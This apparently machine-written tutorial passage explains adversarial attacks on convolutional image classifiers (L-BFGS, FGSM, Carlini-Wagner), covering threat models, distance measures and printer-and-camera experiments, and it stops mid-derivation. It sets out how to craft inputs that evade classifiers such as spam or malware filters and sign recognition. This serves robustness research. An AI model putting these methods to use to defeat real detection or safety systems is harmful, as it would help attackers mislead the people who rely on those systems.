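# Adversarial examples in convolutional image classifiers: the L-BFGS, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks

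## Image classifiers, input gradients and distances between images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained classifier mislabel it. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using a general-purpose optimisation routine, L-BFGS, to construct the images. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 needs only one step. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published three stronger attacks and used them to defeat a defence that had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The weakness matters wherever decisions depend on camera images and someone might gain from a mistake, as with self-driving cars or face recognition.

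In each of these attacks, the attacker writes the image as a vector of pixel values and uses calculus to work out which values to change and in which direction. The attacker needs a formula for the classifier, the derivative of that formula with respect to the pixels, and a measure of how far the altered image is from the original.

### Images as vectors

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In an 8-bit greyscale file, each pixel holds an integer from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour pixel holds three such integers, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers (Hanada, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Listed in a fixed order, those numbers form a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with $n = 30{,}000$.

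Researchers usually divide every pixel value by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The valid input set is then all vectors with entries in $[0,1]$. An image $x$ is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and an altered image $x'$ is another point. The difference $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side (784 values). CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures, each 32 pixels on a side (3,072 values), in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and the version used in its recognition challenge has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

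### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that takes the vector $x$ and returns one score for each class in its class set, the fixed and finite list of labels from which it must choose. A neural network computes these scores in layers. The basic operation is a weighted sum of the incoming values plus a constant, the bias:

$$u = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b.$$

A simple nonlinear function follows, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves $u$ unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Without a nonlinear function between them, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

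In a fully connected layer every unit has its own weight for every incoming value, which gets expensive. A thousand units reading Hanada's 30,000 numbers would need 30 million weights. A convolutional layer instead uses small grids of weights called filters. For a greyscale image and a 3 by 3 filter $K$, the output at position $(i,j)$ is

$$u(i,j) = b + \sum_{a=0}^{2}\sum_{c=0}^{2} K(a,c)\; x(i+a,\, j+c).$$

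In a convolutional layer, a $3 \times 3$ filter slides over a greyscale image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's nine weights by the nine pixel values underneath, then adds up the products and a bias. Suppose that each row of the filter is $(-1, 0, 1)$ and the bias is 0. On a patch of uniform grey, the output is 0. On a patch whose left column is dark (0.2) and whose right column is bright (0.8), it is $3 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 1.8$. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges. In practice, training sets the weights. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern that moves to another part of the image produces the same response there. For a colour image, the filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour channel, and a layer with 64 such filters has 1,728 weights, plus the biases.

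Pooling layers often sit between the convolutional layers. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, which reduces the resolution. One complete network, trained by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) for *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, has five convolutional layers (64 filters in the first, 256 in each of the others) followed by fully connected layers, the last of which has 1,000 outputs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its top-ranked class was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images, and the right class was missing from its top five on 17.7%. These results were slightly better than the published figures for a single network of the design it was based on.

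### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The raw scores that come out of the last layer are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

For example, softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the classifier outputs that class as its label.

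Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Programmers use this property to keep the exponentials from overflowing, by first subtracting the largest logit from all of them (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Softmax also gives the listed classes probabilities that sum to 1, whatever the input is. A digit classifier that receives a photograph of a teapot will still return a digit, possibly with a high probability, unless its designers have added a separate way to reject inputs.

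To train the network, one needs a number for how badly its output fits a given label. The usual choice of loss is cross-entropy. With a single correct label $y$ it reduces to

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\log p_y,$$

the negative logarithm of the probability on that label. In the example above, the loss is 0.408 if the first class is correct and 2.408 if the third one is. It approaches 0 as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

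### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on some of the training images. Each step uses the gradient, which is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient by the chain rule, starting with the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits and working backwards one layer at a time.

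The backward pass that computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights can also compute its derivative with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. In the product $w_i x_i$, for example, the derivative with respect to the weight is $x_i$ and the derivative with respect to the pixel value is $w_i$. The derivatives of the loss with respect to all the pixel values form the input gradient, $g = \nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x,y)$, which has one entry for each value in the image.

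The steps are simple enough to write down:

- At the logits, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. With the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the first class correct, that makes $-0.335$, $0.245$ and $0.090$.
- A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to 0 elsewhere.
- A max-pooling layer sends the derivative back to the position that held the largest value, and 0 to the rest of the window.
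- A convolutional layer convolves the incoming derivatives with a flipped copy of its own filter.

The backward pass takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, however many pixels the image has. Without it, estimating the gradient for an image with 30,000 values would require changing each value slightly and rerunning the network every time.

What makes the input gradient useful is that it gives a linear approximation of the network close to the image at hand:

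$$\text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y) \approx \text{loss}(x, y) + g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n.$$

How far from $x$ this approximation stays accurate depends on the network. Simonyan and colleagues used the same approximation, for the logit of one class, to see which pixels a classification depended on. They took the pixels with the largest derivatives in magnitude to be those that need to change least to affect the score most. They also started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient until the logit of a chosen class was high. For this they preferred logits to softmax probabilities, because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Their attempts with probabilities gave less recognisable pictures.

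### Three ways to measure a perturbation

To call a change small, one has to say how to measure it. Three distances dominate the literature:

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. In colour images Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$.
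- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

Adding the perturbation $\delta = (0.03,\ 0,\ -0.04,\ 0)$ to a greyscale image with four pixels, all at 0.5, gives $(0.53,\ 0.5,\ 0.46,\ 0.5)$. Two pixels differ, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$. The L-infinity distance is 0.04, roughly ten steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

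The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can rank changes to large images very differently. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three. Raising each of the 30,000 values in a colour image by 1/255 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.004 and an L2 distance of about 0.68, but an L0 distance of 10,000 because every pixel has changed. The single white pixel is therefore a far smaller change by L0 but a larger one by L2 and L-infinity, and most people would notice the white pixel first.

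L0 is also not a norm in the strict sense, because doubling a perturbation doubles its L2 and L-infinity size but leaves its L0 count unchanged. (It does satisfy the triangle inequality, since two edits in succession cannot change more pixels than the sum of their separate counts. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) incorrectly says that it does not.) The L0 count changes in jumps, which makes it awkward for any method that relies on gradients.

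None of the three distances matches human perception well. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, although its L2 distance from the original may be large. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and use all three because earlier work did. Papers also scale distances differently. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared differences by the number of pixels before taking the root, so multiplying their "distortion" for MNIST by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ gives the L2 distance.

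### A classifier with four pixels

A network with millions of weights is no good for checking an attack by hand. A linear classifier on the four-pixel image is, and it will serve for each of the attacks. It has two classes, A and B, and a single formula:

$$m(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = (4, -2, 2, -1), \qquad b = -1.05,$$

where $w \cdot x$ stands for $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$. The label is A if $m(x)$ is positive and B if it is negative. For the image $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$,

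$$m(x) = 2 - 1 + 1 - 0.5 - 1.05 = 0.45,$$

so the image belongs to class A.

The margin $m = z_A - z_B$ is the difference between the two logits. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on $m$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{z_A}$ gives $p_A = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, which is 0.61 for $m = 0.45$. The cross-entropy loss for label A is then $-\log 0.61$, or about 0.49.

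The derivative of the margin with respect to the pixels is $w$ at every image, so the linear approximation is exact here. The input gradient of the loss for label A is $-(1 - p_A)\,w$, or about $(-1.56,\ 0.78,\ -0.78,\ 0.39)$. It points opposite to $w$ because a larger margin means a smaller loss. The perturbation $(0.03,\ 0,\ -0.04,\ 0)$ from above changes the margin by $4 \times 0.03 - 2 \times 0.04 = 0.04$, from 0.45 to 0.49, so the label remains A.

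Two measures of the size of $w$ will come up again. Its L2 norm is

$$\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{16 + 4 + 4 + 1} = 5,$$

and its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, is

$$\|w\|_1 = 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9.$$

### Why the 2013 finding came as a surprise

The standard test of a classifier is its error rate on images kept out of the training set, because a network could score perfectly on the training images by memorising them. By 2013 deep networks did very well on this test. Researchers' explanation was that the many nonlinear layers let a network generalise even to regions of pixel space with no training image nearby, such as those containing the same object from another viewpoint. As Szegedy and colleagues point out, this explanation relied on an assumption that the network would still give the correct class a high probability within a small enough radius of a training image. The assumption turned out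 to be false, though it had seemed safe because a change too small to see does not turn one kind of object into another. Good test scores had not revealed the problem because a test set samples pictures as they ordinarily occur, while the misclassified images lay in small pockets that random sampling around a picture would rarely hit but a deliberate search could find.

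## What counts as an adversarial example, and what the attacker is assumed to know

A deliberate search needs a rule for when it has succeeded. Let $C$ be a classifier that gives every image in the valid input set $[0,1]^n$ one label from the class set $\{1, \dots, k\}$, and let $C^*(x)$ be the correct label of $x$, the one a careful person would give. For a chosen distance $D$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, an image $x'$ is an adversarial example made from $x$ if it meets four conditions:

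1. $C(x) = C^*(x)$: the classifier labels the original correctly.
2. $x' \in [0,1]^n$: the altered image is still a valid input.
3. $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$: the altered image is close to the original.
4. $C(x') \neq C^*(x')$: the classifier labels the altered image wrongly.

Condition 1 excludes images that the classifier already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier labels only 80% of images correctly, as their CIFAR-10 network did, an attacker who accepts any wrong label can leave the other 20% unchanged. For ImageNet, they therefore attacked only images that their network, Inception v3, classified correctly.

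Condition 2 rules out solutions that require impossible pixel values. For example, the four-pixel classifier with weights $(4, -2, 2, -1)$ gives the image $(0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ a margin of 0.85. An attacker who may change only the fourth pixel would have to raise it above 1.35 to change the classification, but the maximum pixel value is 1.

Published definitions usually require less than condition 4. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), for instance, require only that the label of $x'$ differ from the label of $x$ in *Adversarial Examples*. The two versions agree as long as the alteration does not change the true label. Attackers cannot check this because they have no formula for $C^*$, so in practice condition 3 has to guarantee it.

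The L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while the fast gradient sign method fixes a limit $\varepsilon$ beforehand and tries to do as much damage as possible within it. With a fixed limit, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack. With smallest perturbations, they can also report two measures that Serban and colleagues take from Bastani and colleagues. Adversarial frequency is the share of images that have an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, and adversarial severity is the average distance from those images to their nearest adversarial examples. If the nearest adversarial examples to three images lie at distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, then at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the frequency is two in three and the severity is 0.035. A network can do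 well on one measure and badly on the other.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the attack fails, a better one may still succeed, and ruling that out requires a proof.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term much more broadly, for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The input doesn't have to start from an original image or stay within a set distance of one. L-BFGS, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner are all based on the narrower definition.

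### Which wrong label

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance, so condition 4 becomes $C(x') = t$. Someone altering a cheque, for example, wants the classifier to read a particular digit, not just any wrong one.

The difficulty of a targeted attack, and so its measured success rate, depends heavily on the target class $t$. Carlini and Wagner therefore report three figures. They pick $t$ at random from the wrong classes for the average case. For the other two, they attack every wrong class and keep the easiest as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. When they ran a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, it succeeded on 100% of images in the best case, 42% in the average case and 0% in the worst case, even though they counted successes with perturbations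 of any size.

The best case is in effect an untargeted attack, since running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result gives the nearest error of any kind. This takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes instead. Untargeted success is also less impressive when there are many classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, note that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They added a version that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image, which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

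An attacker who can reach any chosen class can also reach some wrong class, so untargeted attacks are easier to carry out than targeted ones and harder to defend against. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published results. If a defence appears to resist untargeted attacks better than targeted ones, the untargeted attack was probably poor, for example because its optimiser got stuck.

### What the attacker knows

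An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and every weight, and so can compute the input gradient by backpropagation and test any number of candidate images in private. Carlini and Wagner assume complete access. They argue that this is the cautious choice because an attacker without the weights can train a substitute network and attack that.

With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. An attacker who sees class probabilities can tell whether a small change to the image has helped, but one who sees only the label usually cannot, because the label stays the same until the image crosses into another class. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used only labels. Serban and colleagues place a grey-box attacker between the white-box and black-box cases, with partial knowledge such as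 the training data or the architecture.

The attacker is also assumed to know the set of classes and the set of valid inputs. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they hold automatically on every benchmark.

Knowing the class set lets the attacker name a target and measure how far away it is. The natural measure is the gap between the largest competing logit and the target's logit,

$$\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,$$

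and the attack has succeeded once this is negative. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gap is 1 if the target is the second class and 2 if it is the third. The comparison has to cover every other class. Suppose an attacker aiming for the third class watches only the first and moves the logits to 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The third class now beats the first, but the label is the second class. Someone who doesn't know what the labels are can still try for an untargeted error, since that requires only noticing that the output has changed.

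An attacker who knows the valid input set knows the constraint $x' \in [0,1]^n$, and therefore how far each pixel can still move. A pixel that is already black, for example, can only get lighter. The set is still too large to search exhaustively. As Papernot and colleagues observe, an attacker who could query every valid input would have a copy of the classifier, but for an MNIST image with 256 grey levels there are $256^{784}$ of them, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Knowing the valid input set also helps only if the image reaches the network unchanged, and a service that crops or rescales its uploads changes the input vector.

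The original papers differ in how much of this they spell out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method, is the least explicit.

| Paper | Class set | Valid input set | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | stated, $\{1, \dots, k\}$ | stated as a constraint, $[0,1]^m$ | no attacker described, though the method needs gradients |
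| Goodfellow and colleagues | implicit | implicit, with $[0,1]$ only in a footnote on MNIST | implicit in the use of the gradient |
| Carlini and Wagner | stated, $m$ classes | stated as a constraint, $[0,1]^n$, followed by rounding to integers | stated, architecture and all weights |
| Papernot and colleagues | stated, a predefined set of labels | discussed, but absent from the formula for the attack | stated, labels only |
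| Kurakin and colleagues | implicit in the use of ImageNet | stated, integers from 0 to 255 | stated, full access in the main experiments |

The omission in the 2014 paper matters in practice because its formula moves every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$ without keeping the result in range. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a black background pixel that moves down ends at $-0.25$, which is not a valid pixel value. Kurakin and colleagues clip such values back into range in their iterative version. Papernot and colleagues come closest to stating the general point. Their attacker knows nothing about the network's layers or training data, but they grant that even this attacker must have some idea of the kind of input the network takes, such as images or text, and the kind of output it gives.

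A threat model should also state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to choose a method before seeing the classifier, the defender can collect examples that the method produces and train a network to recognise them. Gilmer and colleagues found that work on defences generally assumes the order that is harder for the defender, in which the attacker adapts to a fixed classifier, but that many papers never say so. They think a clearer statement might have avoided some of the cycle in which researchers proposed detectors and others promptly broke them.

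### Inputs that test the definition

Networks make many strange errors that fail one of the four conditions. Goodfellow and colleagues gave several MNIST classifiers 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each of the 784 values. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers erred on 59.8%. A radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only near particular points, made no errors.

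Goodfellow and colleagues call these inputs rubbish class examples; others call them fooling images. They are not adversarial examples, because they have no correctly classified original to be close to. They also fail condition 2. A value drawn from this distribution lies between 0 and 1 about 34% of the time, so the chance that all 784 values do is around $10^{-366}$. In all likelihood none of the 10,000 samples was a valid image, and a system that accepts only image files would never have received one. The 98.35% figure is good evidence that these networks respond confidently far from their training data, but much weaker evidence about noise that someone could submit.

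An all-black image is valid, and Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network classified it as a 1. It classified an all-white image as an 8. Neither image meets condition 1, because neither has a correct digit. Carlini and Wagner also used their attacks to alter the black image so that the network classified it as each of the ten digits, and a person could not recognise the digit in any of the results. This matters because an earlier attack on the same task had left some of its targets (0, 2, 3 and 5) clearly legible, and an image with a visible 3 is arguably a drawing of a 3.

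Blank images and objects that belong to no class expose a gap in the set of classes more than a weakness to small changes. A face recognition system has the same gap when it is given an image of someone who was never enrolled. If the designers add a "none of these" label, every such input has a correct label, and an attacker who slightly alters an image of a teapot so that it is classified as a 7 has made an adversarial example in the full sense. The extra label would need defending too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on Gaussian noise, but noise plus one step along the sign of the gradient still caused errors.

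Large changes raise the opposite problem, because they can alter the true label. If an attacker adds enough ink to turn a 3 into an 8 and the classifier outputs 8, the classifier is right, but a test that only compares the new label with the old one would still record a successful attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST and justified it in a footnote. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a change of a quarter of the range does not turn ink into background, and people can easily read the altered digits. The limit is tighter on photographs. Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step perturbations of up to 128 grey levels out of 255 reduced accuracy almost to zero, but people could not recognise the pictures at that point either. The researchers confined their later experiments to 16 levels or fewer.

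A classifier can sometimes still label images correctly when noise has made them hard for people to read. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which left them hardly readable, and the classifier still labeled 51% correctly. "Correctly" here can only mean that the classifier gave the label the digit had before the noise was added.

Turning a photograph by a degree or two leaves the content alone but changes a great many pixel values. If the classifier then errs, the image is an adversarial example in spirit and fails condition 3 under all three of the usual distances. (When Goodfellow and colleagues write of "rotating" an input by a small angle, they most likely mean turning the vector $x$ towards the gradient, which is a different operation from turning the picture.)

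Finally, an 8-bit file stores integers, so the valid inputs are a grid of points inside $[0,1]^n$, spaced 1/255 apart. Saving the file rounds each pixel value to the nearest grid point, which erases any change smaller than half a step, about 0.002. An $x'$ that fools the network only before rounding therefore satisfies the formula but fails against the real system. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely matters for the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but that their own attacks make changes small enough to need a repair step after rounding.

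### The dispute over distance

Condition 3 has drawn the most criticism, some of it about perception. The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances belong to the $L_p$ family, and all of them compare two images pixel by pixel. If an image of 28 by 28 pixels has alternating black and white columns, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L2 distance between the two images is 28 and the L-infinity distance is 1, both the largest possible for images of this size, but the stripes look the same to a casual viewer. Natural images are less extreme, but Gilmer and colleagues note that most of them have the same problem.

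Raising $\varepsilon$ to admit such cases does not help, because at any given L2 distance from a photograph, some images look badly damaged and others take a viewer a long time to tell from the original. Even a small $L_p$ change can alter what people see if it removes a few important edges, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022).

Researchers have tried several ways to bring back human judgement. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected human ratings of adversarial images and tested fifteen existing measures of image fidelity as possible replacements for $L_p$. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) made a person's preferences part of the search itself, which needed only a few iterations.

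An advantage of the norms is that a small enough limit guarantees that nobody will notice the change, as Gilmer and colleagues concede. For example, no one can see a change of one grey level in 255. But researchers often use much larger limits. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, put the smallest difference that people can see in a side-by-side comparison at 5 to 10 grey levels, and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST is about 64. Digits changed that much are visibly altered, and the limit ensures only that they remain legible.

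A separate objection is that real attackers seldom need to be invisible in the first place. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit, and looked for a plausible case of each:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways nobody can detect. They found no compelling example.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with cropping or a re-filmed screen.
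- *Non-suspicious input.* A recording gives a command to a voice assistant while sounding innocent to anyone in the room.
- *Content-constrained input.* A spammer can design an image from scratch, provided that it delivers the advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input.* A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything at all.

Well over fifty papers on defences nevertheless used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker starts from a random test image and can change it only within an $L_p$ limit. The most common motivating example was a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues present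 these scenarios as sketches, not complete analyses of particular systems, and they accept that being harder to notice often helps an attacker, for instance by letting the attack run for longer. They don't object to studying small perturbations for reasons other than security.

Serban and colleagues base a reply on those other reasons. They accept most of the criticism where security is concerned, but argue that minimal perturbations matter for robustness, because a worn sensor or a small shift in the data should not change a classifier's answers. This is right, but a worn sensor does not change an image in the worst possible direction in pixel space. Kurakin and colleagues observe that adversarial images fool networks far more often than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. An adversarial example therefore shows that the network has not learned what people use to tell the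 classes apart, but it does not show how often ordinary wear would cause errors.

Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one, which gives another reply to their objection. Anyone free to submit whatever they like can also submit a small perturbation, so a network that fails under a small $L_p$ limit also fails under every looser threat model. But a defence that holds within the limit may still be useless against a pirate who crops the image. The objection therefore seriously weakens claims that such a defence makes a product secure, but has little effect on the case for using small perturbations to expose a fault.

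One can also keep a limit on the perturbation but measure its size differently. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces $L_p$ with a learned distance called LPIPS, which runs both images through a convolutional network, rescales the values inside the network so that those at each position form a vector of length 1, and compares the two sets using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. LPIPS agrees with people much better than pixel differences do, but it relies on a neural network that can itself be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) took a reference image and two others, one of which was more similar to the reference according to both people and the metrics, and looked for a perturbation that would reverse a metric's ranking. Imperceptible changes often did so while human opinion stayed the same.

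### Through a printer and a camera

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can feed pixel values directly to the network. A car or a phone app gets its pixels from a camera, and the attacker controls only the object in front of it. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the perturbation survives being photographed. They used full access to the weights of Inception v3 to make adversarial images, then printed them on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photos automatically using QR codes in the corners. Each condition used 102 images.

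They compared three attacks. The fast method is a single FGSM step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the least-likely-class method takes many small steps towards the class that the network ranks last. For each they calculated a destruction rate: among the images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the share that it got right again once photographed. In a second, "prefiltered" experiment they used only images on which the digital attack had already succeeded with a confidence of at least 0.8. These are the results for a limit of 16 grey levels:

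| Attack | Accuracy on the digital files | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The fast method, the crudest of the attacks, survived printing and photographing best. The least-likely-class method was almost perfect on the digital files but lost most of its effect in the photographs, presumably because it relies on finely coordinated pixel values that printing and photographing disturb. The prefiltered results are consistent with this. Both iterative methods survived less often on images chosen because the attack had worked on them with high confidence, even though that choice should have helped the attacker. Smaller perturbations also survived less often, and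 at a limit of 2 grey levels, printing and photographing undid 61.1% of the fast method's successes on random images.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker using the fast method at 16 levels could expect about two thirds of the photographs to be misclassified. The network also misclassified 20.2% of the photographs of unaltered images, so the perturbation accounts for roughly 43 percentage points. In separate tests on digital files, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones. The researchers also demonstrated that printed images could change the labels given by a phone app running a different network, but they did not report a success rate.

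In the same year, Graese and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion, calling adversarial examples an academic curiosity for text recognition. They simulated a scanner instead of using a real one. On 10,000 FGSM images that had all fooled an MNIST network, shifting the image by one column restored the correct label in 65.29% of cases, and cropping it to 27 by 27 pixels and enlarging it again did so in 78.28%. Adding up the network's predictions for five slightly different crops brought accuracy to 90.94%. Binarization, which turns every pixel black or white, brought it to 99.24%, slightly above the network's accuracy on clean digits. In a first test on ImageNet, a combination of shifting, noise, blur and cropping restored the top label for 63% of 15,000 FGSM images.

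The disagreement probably arose because Graese and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$ only until each image's label changed. Their adversarial examples therefore sat just across the border from the correct class, where almost any disturbance could push them back. Kurakin and colleagues applied the same $\varepsilon$ to every image, which carried many of them well past the border. Binarization is also a special case, because it suits digits, whose pixels are already nearly black or white, but would ruin a photograph. The simulated attacker did not know about the binarization, and a change large enough to take a pixel across the threshold survives it at full strength.

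Graese and colleagues extend their argument to cars, which photograph a sign many times as they approach. Assuming each frame has a 90% chance of a correct label, they calculate the probability of 15 errors in 30 frames as $\binom{30}{15}(0.1)^{15}$ and give the result as about one in a million. The expression equals $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one in six million. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the frames as independent, even though they all show the same altered sign. Graese and colleagues also acknowledge that none of this protects a system that accepts files directly, such as an image filter on a website.

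Neither group designed its perturbations to survive being photographed, and Kurakin and colleagues expected that attackers who did so would do better. By 2018, Serban and colleagues considered it demonstrated that adversarial examples could be used in real-life settings. Succeeding in the physical world could mean making less subtle changes, though. Gilmer and colleagues describe the stop signs that Evtimov and colleagues altered as far from subtle. They consider the changes small only if one counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each pixel changed.

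## The L-BFGS attack and the first evidence

Researchers were attacking classifiers almost a decade before the 2013 paper, though mostly ones simpler than deep networks. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how to get past spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. A spammer can misspell words that count against the message or add words that count in its favour. Starting with the largest weights keeps the text readable because fewer words have to change. Before 2010, other researchers had proposed training filters with more even weights, so that the spammer would have to change more words.

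Some people expected nonlinear classifiers to be safer than linear ones. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear support vector machine (a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training examples of both). Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files through. Biggio and Roli reply that this strategy could fool linear classifiers but was too crude for nonlinear ones, so the result was little evidence of how well the detector would withstand a better attack.

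*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013, describes an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score while staying within a set distance of the original input. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to get it past a linear support vector machine. Small neural networks were harder to evade, because their score was so flat in places that the gradient could not guide the attack. The researchers got around this by adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones. They also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

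According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what deep networks had learned about objects, so they looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. They expected the search to alter the background or the structure of the object, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

### Replacing the label with a penalty

For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a target label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues look for the perturbation $r$ that solves

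$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The label constraint makes this hard. A label stays constant while the pixels change and then switches all at once, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction to follow. The images with label $l$ can also form a very irregular region, or several separate ones.

Untargeted attacks have the further difficulty that the optimisation problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier, as Tabacof and Valle (2015) point out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. For example, a linear classifier could label a one-pixel image B if the pixel's value is below 0.4, A if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C if it is above 0.6. If the correct label is A, then 0.3 and 0.7 are both errors, but 0.5, halfway between them, is not. A search in one direction therefore may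 not lead to the nearest error. Choosing a target class removes this problem for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network.

Szegedy and colleagues replace the label constraint with a penalty:

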